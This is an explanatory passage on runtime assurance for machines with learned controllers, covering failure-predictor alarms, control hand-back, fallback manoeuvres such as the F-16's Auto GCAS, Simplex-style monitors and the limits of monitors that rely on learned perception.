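FIPER's alarms came, on average, 30 percent of the way through the maximum run length. The time left to prevent a failure may be much shorter than the remaining 70 percent, because a rope can become impossible to recover long before the robot runs out of steps. Measuring how useful the alarms are would require handing over control at each one and counting how many runs the fallback saves.

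Acting too early is also a problem. To set the timing of Auto GCAS, researchers asked pilots in 1995 to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these flights, the designers treated a recovery as a nuisance if it started 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment. They could let the system wait that long because they could calculate that moment. A failure predictor gives a probability of failure but usually no deadline.

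The system also needs a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. If the learned controller resumes as soon as the alarm stops, it may immediately cause another, and control then switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. One remedy is to use two thresholds. A drone's learned controller might hand over when the drone comes within 5 metres of an obstacle, but resume only when it is 15 metres away. Another remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and other systems wait for a person to reset them.

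The fallback must also suit the situation. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands on a busy road because its camera network has become unreliable. For a robot that has to stop while carrying a mug, *Physical AI* (2026) suggests setting the mug down, but this requires a suitable surface within reach. Auto GCAS has a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, and does not start it if the aircraft is flying too slowly or the angle of attack is already very high. If the fallback is a person, they need time to understand what is happening, and they may have little information, like the crew of Air France flight 447.

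### A boundary around the machine

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to predict the learned model's errors, because they set limits on the machine's physical state, as flight-envelope protection does. In the best-known form, the Simplex design, a monitor passes the learned controller's commands through until the machine nears a limit, then switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this backup need not do everything the learned controller does, as long as it keeps the machine safe.

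The boundary must leave room for the backup to work. A car that is about to hit a wall has not yet broken the rule against hitting it, but it may already be unable to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the strongest braking, the car is safe only if

v² ≤ 2ad

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop before a wall 50 metres away if it is travelling at up to about 22 metres per second. The monitor switches to the brakes just before the car reaches this limit.

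For more complicated machines, engineers often can't write down such a formula. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate what the backup controller would do from the current state. It lets the learned controller continue as long as the simulated path avoids danger and ends in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as standing still or, for an aircraft, flying in a circle. Auto GCAS works similarly, comparing the path of its recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain.

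The proof that this works doesn't depend on how the main controller decides what to do, so the controller can be a neural network or a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, which did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

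A boundary on the physical state is especially useful for learned controllers because it stays the same when engineers retrain them, even though their mistakes can change. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify the boundary again when they change the main controller. Engineers do need an accurate model of the machine, but if they are unsure of the model, they can build that uncertainty into the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a method that learns how the machine moves, calculates a range of possible future states, and switches to the backup when recovery becomes too uncertain.

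Runtime assurance covers only the dangers that engineers can express as limits on the state. It can keep a robot arm from moving too fast, but it can't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong medicine. An X-ray classifier has no physical state to limit.

### When the learned part measures the state

The approach is weakest when the monitor relies on a learned model to locate the machine. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) considers a vehicle in which a network estimates the distance from the centre of the lane, and an ordinary controller steers by that estimate. Suppose the limit is 1 metre and the vehicle is 1.5 metres off centre, but the network estimates 0.1 metres. A monitor that uses the same estimate would miss the violation, and even if it handed over control, the backup controller would steer by the same wrong estimate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026)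 likewise warns that a safety filter can repeat the main controller's failure if both use the same corrupted camera images.

Conventional sensors can fail too. A faulty navigation unit could in principle make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its inputs and does not start a recovery if a unit it relies on has failed. Checks like these catch missing or absurd readings, but not a wrong estimate that looks plausible, such as 0.1 metres from the centre of the lane.

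The best remedy is to measure the state without the learned model, as a landing aircraft can with satellite and radio instruments. This is harder for a car that has to avoid pedestrians, because their positions are part of the state and no instrument measures them without some interpretation.

Otherwise, the monitor can allow for errors in the estimate. The usual guarantees for safety filters assume that the full state is known, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that filters need special versions when it isn't. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents one for an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways by camera. The method calculates a set of possible positions that includes the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent, and allows an action only if it is safe from every position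 in the set. For example, if the aircraft might be near either edge of the taxiway, it may steer neither left nor right.

The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of decisions. If each set has an independent 1 percent chance of missing the true position, the chance of at least one miss in 100 decisions is 63 percent, although many misses would do no harm. The 99 percent rate also holds only in conditions like those in the calibration images. If these show clear weather, the sets may be wrong much more often in fog, and the monitor would have no independent measurement with which to detect the errors.
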